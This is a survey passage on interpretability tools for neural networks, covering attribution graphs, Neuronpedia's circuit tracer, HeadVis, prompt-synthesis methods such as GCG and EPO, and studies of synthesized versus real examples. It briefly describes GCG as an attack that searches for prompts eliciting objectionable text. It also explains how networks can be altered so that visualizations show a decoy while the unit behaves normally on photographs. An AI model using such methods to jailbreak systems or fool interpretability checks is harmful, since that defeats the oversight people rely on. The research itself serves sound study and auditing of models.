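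Researchers call this a virtual weight. Like the weights in Distill, it is the same for every input. But features share the residual stream in superposition, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has a nonzero weight. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) defines interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and a "Texas" feature reads the direction (1, 0). Of two earlier features, "Dallas" writes (0.6, 0.8) and "knitting" writes (0.8, −0.6). The virtual weights to Texas are 0.6 from Dallas and 0.8 from knitting, so a page that sorted them by size would put knitting first. But the knitting weight might never matter, because other inputs could push the Texas feature down by more than 0.8 when the text is about knitting.

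One remedy is to take into account how often the two features are active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, multiply the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only the tokens where the target is active too:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

If Dallas has an activation of 1 on ten tokens in every thousand where Texas is also active, and knitting is never active together with Texas, the scores are 0.006 and 0. Ameisen and colleagues tried a close variant on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated concepts. The corrected list made much more sense, but some extremely small weights rose to the top because the features they connected were so often active together.

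The correction also handles inhibition badly. If a feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so its score is zero. The correction would have removed most of the explanation for Distill's black-and-white detectors, which colour detectors switch off.

Olah, Turner and Conerly reproduced the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) by squeezing 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained two copies of the network from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This resembles the two "pone" features from 2023, which had almost nothing in common except the full stop. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so hiding the small weights wouldn't have separated the two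 kinds.

In the 2026 work on a tiny language model, a transformer trained on real text, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. When the researchers sorted the weights by their measured effect on the output, "utions" dropped out, and upper-case continuations such as "T" and "E" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") took the top places. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were useful, so the size of a weight alone doesn't show whether it is useful.

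Removing interference weights still leaves a lot to display. The tiny model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The researchers roughly estimate that the helpful weights alone outnumber the original parameters.

### Connections that depend on the text

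In InceptionV1, a wheel detector excites the car detector from a fixed set of positions below it. A transformer has no such fixed positions, because the earlier tokens its attention heads take information from vary with the text.

Researchers divide a head's work into two parts, for which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives working definitions. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much one token attends to another. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what effect the head has once it attends there. If $\mathbf{r}_q$ is the residual stream at the current token and $\mathbf{r}_k$ the stream at an earlier one, the head computes

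$$\text{score}(q,k)=\mathbf{r}_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\mathbf{r}_k$$

and converts the scores for all the available tokens into shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention pattern.

Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4, and one attention head connects it to a feature at a later token with a weight of 0.5. The Dallas feature contributes 2 to the later feature if the head puts all of its attention on the Dallas token, but only 0.2 if it puts a tenth there. A page for the Dallas feature could list the weight, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the connection mattered in any particular sentence.

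### Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which InfoQ (2024) covered in March, avoids this difficulty by starting from one prompt. A user might enter "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and ask why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" as the next token. The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features that contribute to that prediction and shows an automatically generated label for each. The user can also ask why a head attends to a particular token.

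From there, the user can trace connections between components and ablate components to see how the output changes, without writing code. A companion site, Neuron Viewer, describes individual components. Jan Leike of OpenAI called the debugger a "quick and easy way to discover circuits manually". Several of its developers, including Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and William Saunders, had worked on OpenAI's 2023 neuron labels. In the debugger, the labels describe components while the user investigates a single prediction.

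OpenAI built the debugger for small language models. Many of the components it lists are ordinary neurons and attention heads, so an important one may still have several unrelated meanings.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which show the steps from a prompt to one output token as a diagram of features. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method and its interface. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

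The features come from transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons, and researchers can trace connections between features without going through polysemantic neurons. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

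Each node in the graph is one of the following:

- a feature that is active at a particular token
- a token of the prompt
- a candidate for the next token
- an error node, which holds whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at that point

An edge is the source's activation multiplied by its weight to the target on this prompt:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

An edge's weight includes routes through attention heads. The method fixes the attention patterns and the normalization at the values the model computed for this prompt, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold. In a made-up example, a Texas feature receives 2 from a Dallas feature, 0.5 from a feature for the word "state" and −0.3 from an error node, for a total of 2.2.

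The knitting feature from the earlier example has an activation of zero on this prompt, so its edge to Texas is zero however large the virtual weight is. Olah, Turner and Conerly write that their group studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An interference weight can still appear if both features are active, but the millions of inactive features no longer clutter the display.

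### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the program scales the absolute sizes of the edges into each node so that they add up to one. It then multiplies these shares along each path from a node to the output and adds the results to get the node's score. If "say Austin" supplies three-quarters of the output's input, and Texas supplies two-thirds of the input to "say Austin", then Texas scores 0.5 through that path, even if it has no direct edge to the output. Because the shares use absolute sizes, inhibition counts as much as excitation, as it did in Distill's ranking of neighbours.

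The program keeps the nodes that account for a chosen share of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues give the results for one prompt, where the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from what the graph displays rather than from errors or deleted nodes. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but raises the unexplained share from 13% to 30%. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand as a compromise.

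Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the interface lets readers explore them a little at a time. Hovering over or clicking a node opens a display much like the 2024 feature page, next to the feature's connections. The researchers used both the display and the connections to label features. They sometimes started with an automatic label but generally found human labels more reliable.

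Readers can also select nodes for a smaller graph and combine them into groups, which Anthropic calls supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one group because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

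They made these groups by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagrams in the two papers therefore reflect a good deal of interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent the groups were and left readers to judge them in the interactive graphs.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have used a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

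After opening the feature displays and grouping similar features, the researchers could follow two main paths. In one, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and in the other, features for the word "capital" promote a group that makes the model name a capital. Both paths lead to features that raise the score of the token "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to these features that bypasses Texas, so both explanations are partly right.

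The graph describes a model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features. Forcing the Dallas features to negative values weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

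In the most convincing test, the researchers used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features shouldn't have produced California's capital.

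Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answer. Agreement between the graph and the effects on other features is weaker evidence, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees some of the direct effects. In a broader check on 20 prompts in a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions became much less accurate many layers after the change.

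Lindsey and colleagues also chose the Dallas example from their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For one malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### A graph for one prompt

The weights between InceptionV1's wheel and car detectors are the same for every photograph, but the edge from Dallas to Texas applies only to one sentence. The researchers gave up weights that hold for every input to get connections they could read. A reader needs another graph to find out whether the model uses the same path in another sentence.

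Two graphs may contain different features even when the model's output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although each prompt had features that promote the word. A reader who found such a feature in one graph and called it the "say 'during'" feature would wrongly expect it to be active whenever Haiku says "during".

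Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To see this suppression, the researchers compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and added the features active in either. With only the first prompt, they would have had to guess which of the millions of inactive features to include.

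Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as finding understandable units with understandable connections that hold for every input, and say that their graphs fall short of it. They came closer for arithmetic, where most of the virtual weights made sense once they restricted Haiku's features to those active on two-digit additions. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connect to features for sums ending in 5. They published an interactive display of such weights for 2,931 features of the 18-layer model. The display works because it leaves out most of the unrelated features that would cause confusing interference.

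### The circuit tracer on Neuronpedia

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the library, and Decode Research built the Neuronpedia interface. Researchers could generate, annotate and share graphs for open models, and test hypotheses by changing a feature's value. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

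Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that visitors to Neuronpedia could enter a prompt for Gemma 2 2B and get a graph in a few seconds. By mid-June they had made almost 5,000 graphs. Each graph, and any smaller graph a reader selects from it, has its own link, so someone making a claim about a circuit can link to the exact nodes involved. Hovering over a node shows Neuronpedia's information on the feature. Researchers who use other models or methods can upload their own graphs if the files follow a published format.

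Labels also had to fit on a graph's nodes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* recipe shortened one 23-word description to "sounds". The recipe gives the labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes and the tokens that immediately followed its strongest activations. For a feature that an older method had labelled "citation numbers", those following tokens were all "8", and the new label was "say 8". The new label describes how the feature contributes to a path to the output, which is what a reader of a graph wants to know.

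The public graphs for Gemma use a separate transcoder for each layer, so they can contain longer chains of similar features than graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country. With separate transcoders, one path passed through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but the longer one is more accurate if the model strengthens the signal step by step.

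In 2026 Neuronpedia reported that the circuit tracer now supported transcoders that use TopK, as OpenAI's autoencoders did. It also listed Circuit-Motifs, Michael J. Kenney's project to find small patterns of connections that recur in attribution graphs.

### HeadVis

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that a head attended to that token because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

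*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a browser for attention heads. It opens on a scatter plot with one point per head. Users choose what the axes and colours represent, such as a head's layer or how often it copies a repeated pattern, and look for heads with extreme values.

Selecting a head shows text examples grouped by the head's maximum attention strength, much as feature pages group examples by activation interval. Each token's colour shows how strongly it attends to another token, and hovering over the token shows which one. In a poem, the end of "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream".

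To explain a pair of tokens like this, HeadVis splits the head's score into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q,k)\approx\sum_{i,j}f_i(q)\,f_j(k)\;\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

$f_i(q)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the token that attends, and $f_j(k)$ is that of feature $j$ at the token it attends to. With 200 active features at each token, there are 40,000 pairs, so the tool ranks them. For "gleam", the top pair was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. A similar calculation for the OV circuit showed that, after matching the words by sound, the head copied the line break to predict that the line would end.

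One early attention head, which Anthropic had previously studied for its role in measuring line width, turned out to do three things. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokenizer has split "interpretability". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's internal activations to check this, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Few of the examples they browsed fell outside them.

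When the researchers put each year from 1000 to 1999 into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The displays of attention patterns and attributions had suggested that it handles the whole range, and the researchers don't explain the cutoff.

A head in the middle of the model was harder to understand. Its strongest examples were mostly about places, with some people and teams. In one example, the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues began to suspect that the head attends more to things that don't belong together. They tried their own sentences and found that "Europe" attended to Zambia, the one non-European country in a list.

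They then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, although one wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The head's weights fit this result. In the model's residual stream, a country is slightly similar to its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. Once the head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for others. The head therefore suppresses attention to members of the same set, which leaves more attention for the outsider.

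This explains the test sentences well but only partly explains the head's ordinary examples. Some of those examples aren't about places, and others show attention between places in the same region, with no place from outside it. In one text, "Ivory" from "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. The attributions showed a Zambia feature active on "a", which a reader could not have guessed from coloured tokens alone. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia features onto "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

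The researchers found the earlier head by ranking all the heads on one pair of tokens, and the outsider pattern by typing in their own sentences. The open-source release of HeadVis includes neither function, but its demo lets readers browse examples that Anthropic computed in advance for every head of Gemma 3 1B and some heads of Haiku.

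## Why did synthesized images lose their place, and where are they still used?

In 2020 every unit's page on Microscope had a synthesized image, but the browsers for language models never had them. Perhaps the method did not carry over from images to text. Or perhaps synthesized images had always been less informative than real examples, and researchers eventually noticed.

The dates suggest that synthesized images lost their place because of the difficulty with text rather than the evidence against them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues) presented strong evidence against synthesized images in October 2020. Five months later, OpenAI still made one for every neuron in its CLIP release. Image browsers kept the synthesized images after that evidence appeared, and the images disappeared when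 researchers moved on to language models.

### Why text is hard to synthesize

Tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed in tiny steps. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and almost all the points between two embeddings don't correspond to any token.

One way around this is to adjust the embeddings as if they were pixels and substitute the nearest real tokens at the end. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that the activation can collapse at that last step. Other researchers had replaced the choice of a token with a smooth approximation, which worked moderately well on small models but failed on BERT, a Google language model from 2018.

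A better method came from research on attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, searches for prompts that make a model produce objectionable text. It uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. If $\mathbf{e}_{t_i}$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_v$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the activation $f$ is

$$\Delta f\approx(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_{t_i})\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{t_i}}f$$

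The program samples replacements with high estimates, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one.

It has to run the model because the gradient estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an embedding is a single number $e$, the activation is $2e-e^2$, and the current token is at 0, where the gradient is 2. For a token at 1, the estimated gain is 2 and the real gain is 1. For a token at 3, the estimated gain is 6, but the activation falls by 3. Pixels can be changed in steps small enough for this straight-line estimate to hold, but swapping a token changes the embedding by much more.

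*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested how useful the estimate is on 50 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. Of the replacements GCG tried, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranks of the shortlist. The largest gains tended to be near the top, so the gradient helps only a little.

### Fluent dreaming

GCG on its own produces gibberish, a mixture of scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text:

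$$\text{score}=a-\lambda C,\qquad C=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $a$ is the activation that a prompt of $n$ tokens produces, and $P$ is the probability a language model assigns to each token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. $C$, the average cross-entropy, is large when the model assigns the prompt a low probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters. No single value suits every feature, so the algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each the best so far for a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token. The resulting prompts range from fairly natural text to nonsense that activates the feature strongly.

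The main example is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open model. It responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "i.e." and "for example". EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish "ejemplo" and doubled phrases such as "ie example, if". The doubled phrases suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several cues. A search through real text would be unlikely to find them, because nobody writes that way. Even at a cross-entropy typical of ordinary text, the synthesized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens.

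The method gives inconsistent results, though. In 60 runs from different random starts, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, this neuron responds to many things unrelated to examples, so a feature page based on one unlucky run could have shown a prompt that had nothing to do with the neuron's clearest role. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the strongest prompts made no obvious sense.

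Thompson and colleagues also tried random directions in the residual stream. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached higher activations than a search through 100 million tokens of existing text, but when they kept only prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, searching existing text did slightly better.

### Text synthesis for learned features

Thompson and colleagues left sparse autoencoders to later work. In *ContextBench* (2025), Graham, Stevinson and colleagues tested several methods on 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of their additions to EPO pauses the search every 15 steps, freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and has a second model rewrite the rest. This lets the search change several tokens at once. Otherwise, a word made of two tokens is hard to reach, because swapping in only one half gives a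 worse result than before.

With this addition, EPO beat the best example from the training text on 97% of the features, compared with 95% for plain EPO. Graham and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each feature's Neuronpedia label and top examples and asked it to write a strongly activating prompt. Its prompts beat the best real example on only 17% of features.

Two cases suggest that EPO could help a browser's readers, because the existing pages would have led them to the wrong descriptions. The top examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO produced higher activations with famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading label and turned out to respond mostly to the number "1".

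Some of the winning prompts behind the 97% figure may be quite odd. Graham and colleagues counted prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they say matches human writing. But Thompson and colleagues measured an average of 3.7 for 12-token passages of ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which puts 9 almost five standard deviations above the average. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and lengths of text.

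Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, first builds prompts by adding probable tokens, then starts swapping tokens. It keeps several groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on the same one. On 486 Gemma features, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% and than EPO for 79%. EPO also usually lost to GCG in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, while Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG 92% of the time. The two results are compatible because Graham and colleagues excluded most of GCG's prompts as too unnatural, while Cardoso and colleagues counted only activation.

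Fluency may not make prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be rated higher, with a correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG, and ADAPT's prompts were rated clearly higher than GCG's.

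The raters, however, saw each feature's dataset examples and a written explanation next to the prompts, so they were judging whether the prompt showed a pattern they could already see. This is a sensible way to compare two synthesis methods, but it doesn't test whether the prompt would add anything to a feature's page.

### The cost of one more page

Text synthesis now works well enough to be useful on some features, so browsers probably leave it out more because of the computation it needs than because it is difficult. Each feature needs its own run, which takes about 80 seconds on a single GPU in Cardoso and colleagues' set-up, and about 200 seconds in Thompson and colleagues'. Finding dataset examples also takes a lot of computation, but a single pass over the text serves all the features.

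The widely used dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in all. If each prompt takes 80 seconds to synthesize, one GPU would need about 13 months to make one for every feature. The 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take 30 years at that speed, and Claude is presumably much larger than Gemma.

Synthesis still suits someone who cares about only one direction, because it takes a minute or two, while the alternative is to scan millions of tokens for a single result. It can also target combinations that may not occur in any collection of text. Cardoso and colleagues asked for a prompt that activates both a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets, and got one containing "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*. This is useful for a researcher with a particular question,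 but less so for a browser, whose pages have to be prepared before anyone has asked one.

### Synthesized images against photographs

None of this applies to image models, where synthesis works and rendering a few thousand units takes a manageable amount of compute. The question for these models is whether the pictures help people.

Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels of InceptionV1, the network used in much of the earlier work with synthesized images. A participant saw reference images for a channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very weakly. The references were either all synthesized or all photographs. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

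In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with photographs. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The photographs also made them more confident and almost four seconds faster on average. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthesized images.

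A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a larger gap, 72% for synthesized images against 91% for photographs. Photographs also worked better when people saw only one reference image, which is closer to how many papers present a unit. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels chosen as especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones, so a poor choice of channels doesn't explain the outcome.

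Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because participants were also tested on photographs, and matching a dog to another dog is easier than matching it to a swirl of fur and eyes. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to know how a network behaves on real images. That seems reasonable for someone who opens a page to learn what a unit will do in practice. The task was also easy, since one of the two photographs activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. Participants could choose correctly with only a vague idea of what activates the channel, which they could get from a row of similar photographs.

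### Can a real example separate cause from correlation?

Defenders of synthesized images usually argue that they can separate features that appear together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always come with dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs can't show which of the two a unit responds to. On this view, a synthesized image contains only what raised the activation, so it should help most when the reader needs to know exactly which part of a picture matters.

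Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel detects eyes should expect covering the eyes to reduce its activation more than covering the ears.

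The study involved 323 people recruited online and two experts, who were the first authors. Fifty online participants saw each kind of reference:

| References shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, with or without other changes | 66–67% |

(The abstract gives 68% for synthesized images.)

The last row covers nine photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, and a mixture of five photographs and four synthesized images. The mixture is the closest to a Microscope page, but it gave people no measurable extra insight on this task compared with the rest. Showing both kinds of image is still a reasonable precaution.

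Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, without looking at the references, would have been right 63% of the time. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the participants' results.

The result is poor for all the displays, not only for synthesized images. The uncertainty was several percentage points, so a small advantage for synthesized images could have gone unnoticed. A fixed square may also cover both the eyes and half the face, in which case even someone who knew exactly what the unit responds to couldn't use that knowledge to choose. Still, the test was of a kind in which defenders of synthesized images expected them to have an advantage, and that advantage did not appear.

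Defenders of synthesized images are right about the logic but probably overrate how much a reader gets from it. The images helped the circuits researchers see that a curve detector wasn't a clock detector, but an ordinary reader may be unable to say what such a picture shows. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants described the pictures as exhausting to understand.

Cardoso and colleagues make the same argument for text, where a feature might respond to a topic or to the language most of the examples happen to be written in. But readers of Neuronpedia can look for the cause by editing a sentence and watching the activation change, and Logan Riggs Smith's 2023 display did so by deleting tokens one by one. These methods start from real text and change one thing at a time. They serve much of the purpose that synthesized images were meant to serve, and their results are easier to read.

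### Newer and larger networks

Both studies used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended this kind of experiment to nine networks and the two most common ways of displaying a unit. Interpretability didn't improve with model size or the amount of training data. The newest networks even seemed harder to interpret than the older ones.

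Much of the early enthusiasm for browsing neurons came from work on InceptionV1, which was unusually easy to interpret. If a developer rebuilt Microscope for a recent vision model, with one page per neuron, readers would probably find the pages harder to interpret, whether they showed synthesized images or dataset examples.

### How a network can show a misleading picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic problem. They altered networks so that synthesized images of a unit showed whatever the researchers chose, while the unit still responded normally to photographs.

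The trick relies on the fact that synthesized images don't look like photographs, so a network can learn to tell them apart. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

$$g(x)=n(x)\,a(x)+\big(1-n(x)\big)\,b(x)$$

where $n(x)$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for anything else, $a$ is the unit's original response and $b$ is a decoy. Let $a$ be a car detector and $b$ a flower detector. On photographs, $g$ detects cars. But the synthesis program starts from noise, where $n$ is 0, so every step it takes makes the image a better flower. Unless the image comes to resemble a photograph, the program never encounters the car detector at all. Someone checking the page would see a harmless flower.

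Ordinary networks aren't deliberately built with such a switch, so Geirhos and colleagues also studied unaltered networks and found that they too process synthesized images very differently from real ones. This weakens the assumption that whatever excites a unit in a synthesized image also excites it in a photograph, though it doesn't prove that the synthesized images are wrong.

They also proved that synthesized images can reliably reveal a unit's behaviour only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. For example, one unit might give 10 for a perfect picture of a car and 0 for everything else, while another gives 10 for the same picture and 9 for every dog. Both have the same synthesized image. Knowing where a function is highest doesn't reveal its values elsewhere unless one already knows something about its shape.

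A theorem of this kind is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that synthesized images from real networks are usually misleading, and people in the 2020 experiment got 82% right with them. A list of the strongest dataset examples has much the same weakness, because in this case it would show ten cars and no dogs. But a browser can fix that by sampling real images from lower activation intervals, while the standard synthesis method only searches for images that maximize activation.

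### What vision browsers show now

Some developers responded by improving the pictures. In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues published Lens, a website with synthesized images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method also builds an image from waves, but it fixes the strength of each wave at the average for real photographs and changes only where the crests fall. This keeps it from adding extra fine detail, so it produces more natural pictures for deep networks, where the older method often gives poor results.

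Work on vision dictionaries has moved towards real images. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They then labelled 6,600 features by hand. For each feature, their display shows the image that activates it most, the most strongly activated patch and the class. They designed the display to imitate the pages for language-model features, whereas text browsers had earlier been influenced by image browsers.

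Adding the patch and the class made features much easier to interpret. The patch is especially useful in early layers. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from a whole photograph of a building.

Kim and colleagues, along with 16 people from outside the field, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like a vanishing point or the narrow space between two objects. The study didn't compare real images with synthesized ones, so it's unclear from the ratings whether synthesized images would have helped with the difficult cases.

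Researchers kept one of the older displays based on artificial images. To study curve detectors, they plotted each feature's response against the angle of a curve, as *Curve Detectors* had done for InceptionV1, and found that the features together cover all the angles. A drawn curve is also artificial, but the researcher chooses what it contains, so the result is much easier to interpret than an image made by an optimizer.

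Projects that continue the Microscope tradition still feature synthesized images prominently. The 2026 recreation for InceptionV1 and the CLIP dataset on Hugging Face pair them with photographs, and Youngjin Shin's playground is built around them. All three cover networks on which the method already worked by 2021.

### What "feature vis" came to mean

When *Feature Visualization* was published in 2017, the term meant creating an input by optimization. Thompson and colleagues used the same method for text but called it dreaming, because their results had "no visual content".

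Others did the opposite and kept the name "feature visualization" without the method. Kim and colleagues write that their display "mimics feature visualization" in language models, but it shows pages of real examples. In May 2026 Luger and colleagues at Anthropic called "feature vis" an essential tool for studying features and neurons, referring to displays of how a unit activates "across the full data distribution". This is close to what the 2017 authors contrasted with their own method.

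The older meaning of "feature visualization" is still in use. Three months before HeadVis, Cardoso and colleagues used the term for optimized prompts and presented it as the alternative to searching a dataset. Anyone who sees the term in a recent paper has to check whether the examples come from a dataset or were synthesized.

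## How far can a reader trust what a feature page suggests?

A feature page can mislead a reader about what the unit does even if all the activations it shows are correct.

### Ten sentences from one dataset

The year before Neuroscope opened, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the pattern in these sentences differed between datasets. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about what particular songs mean, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates, and in those from a collection of novels, people took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A reader who saw only the Quora sentences might have called it a song-title unit.

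To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for units, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, so a clear pattern in ten sentences doesn't show that a unit is meaningful.

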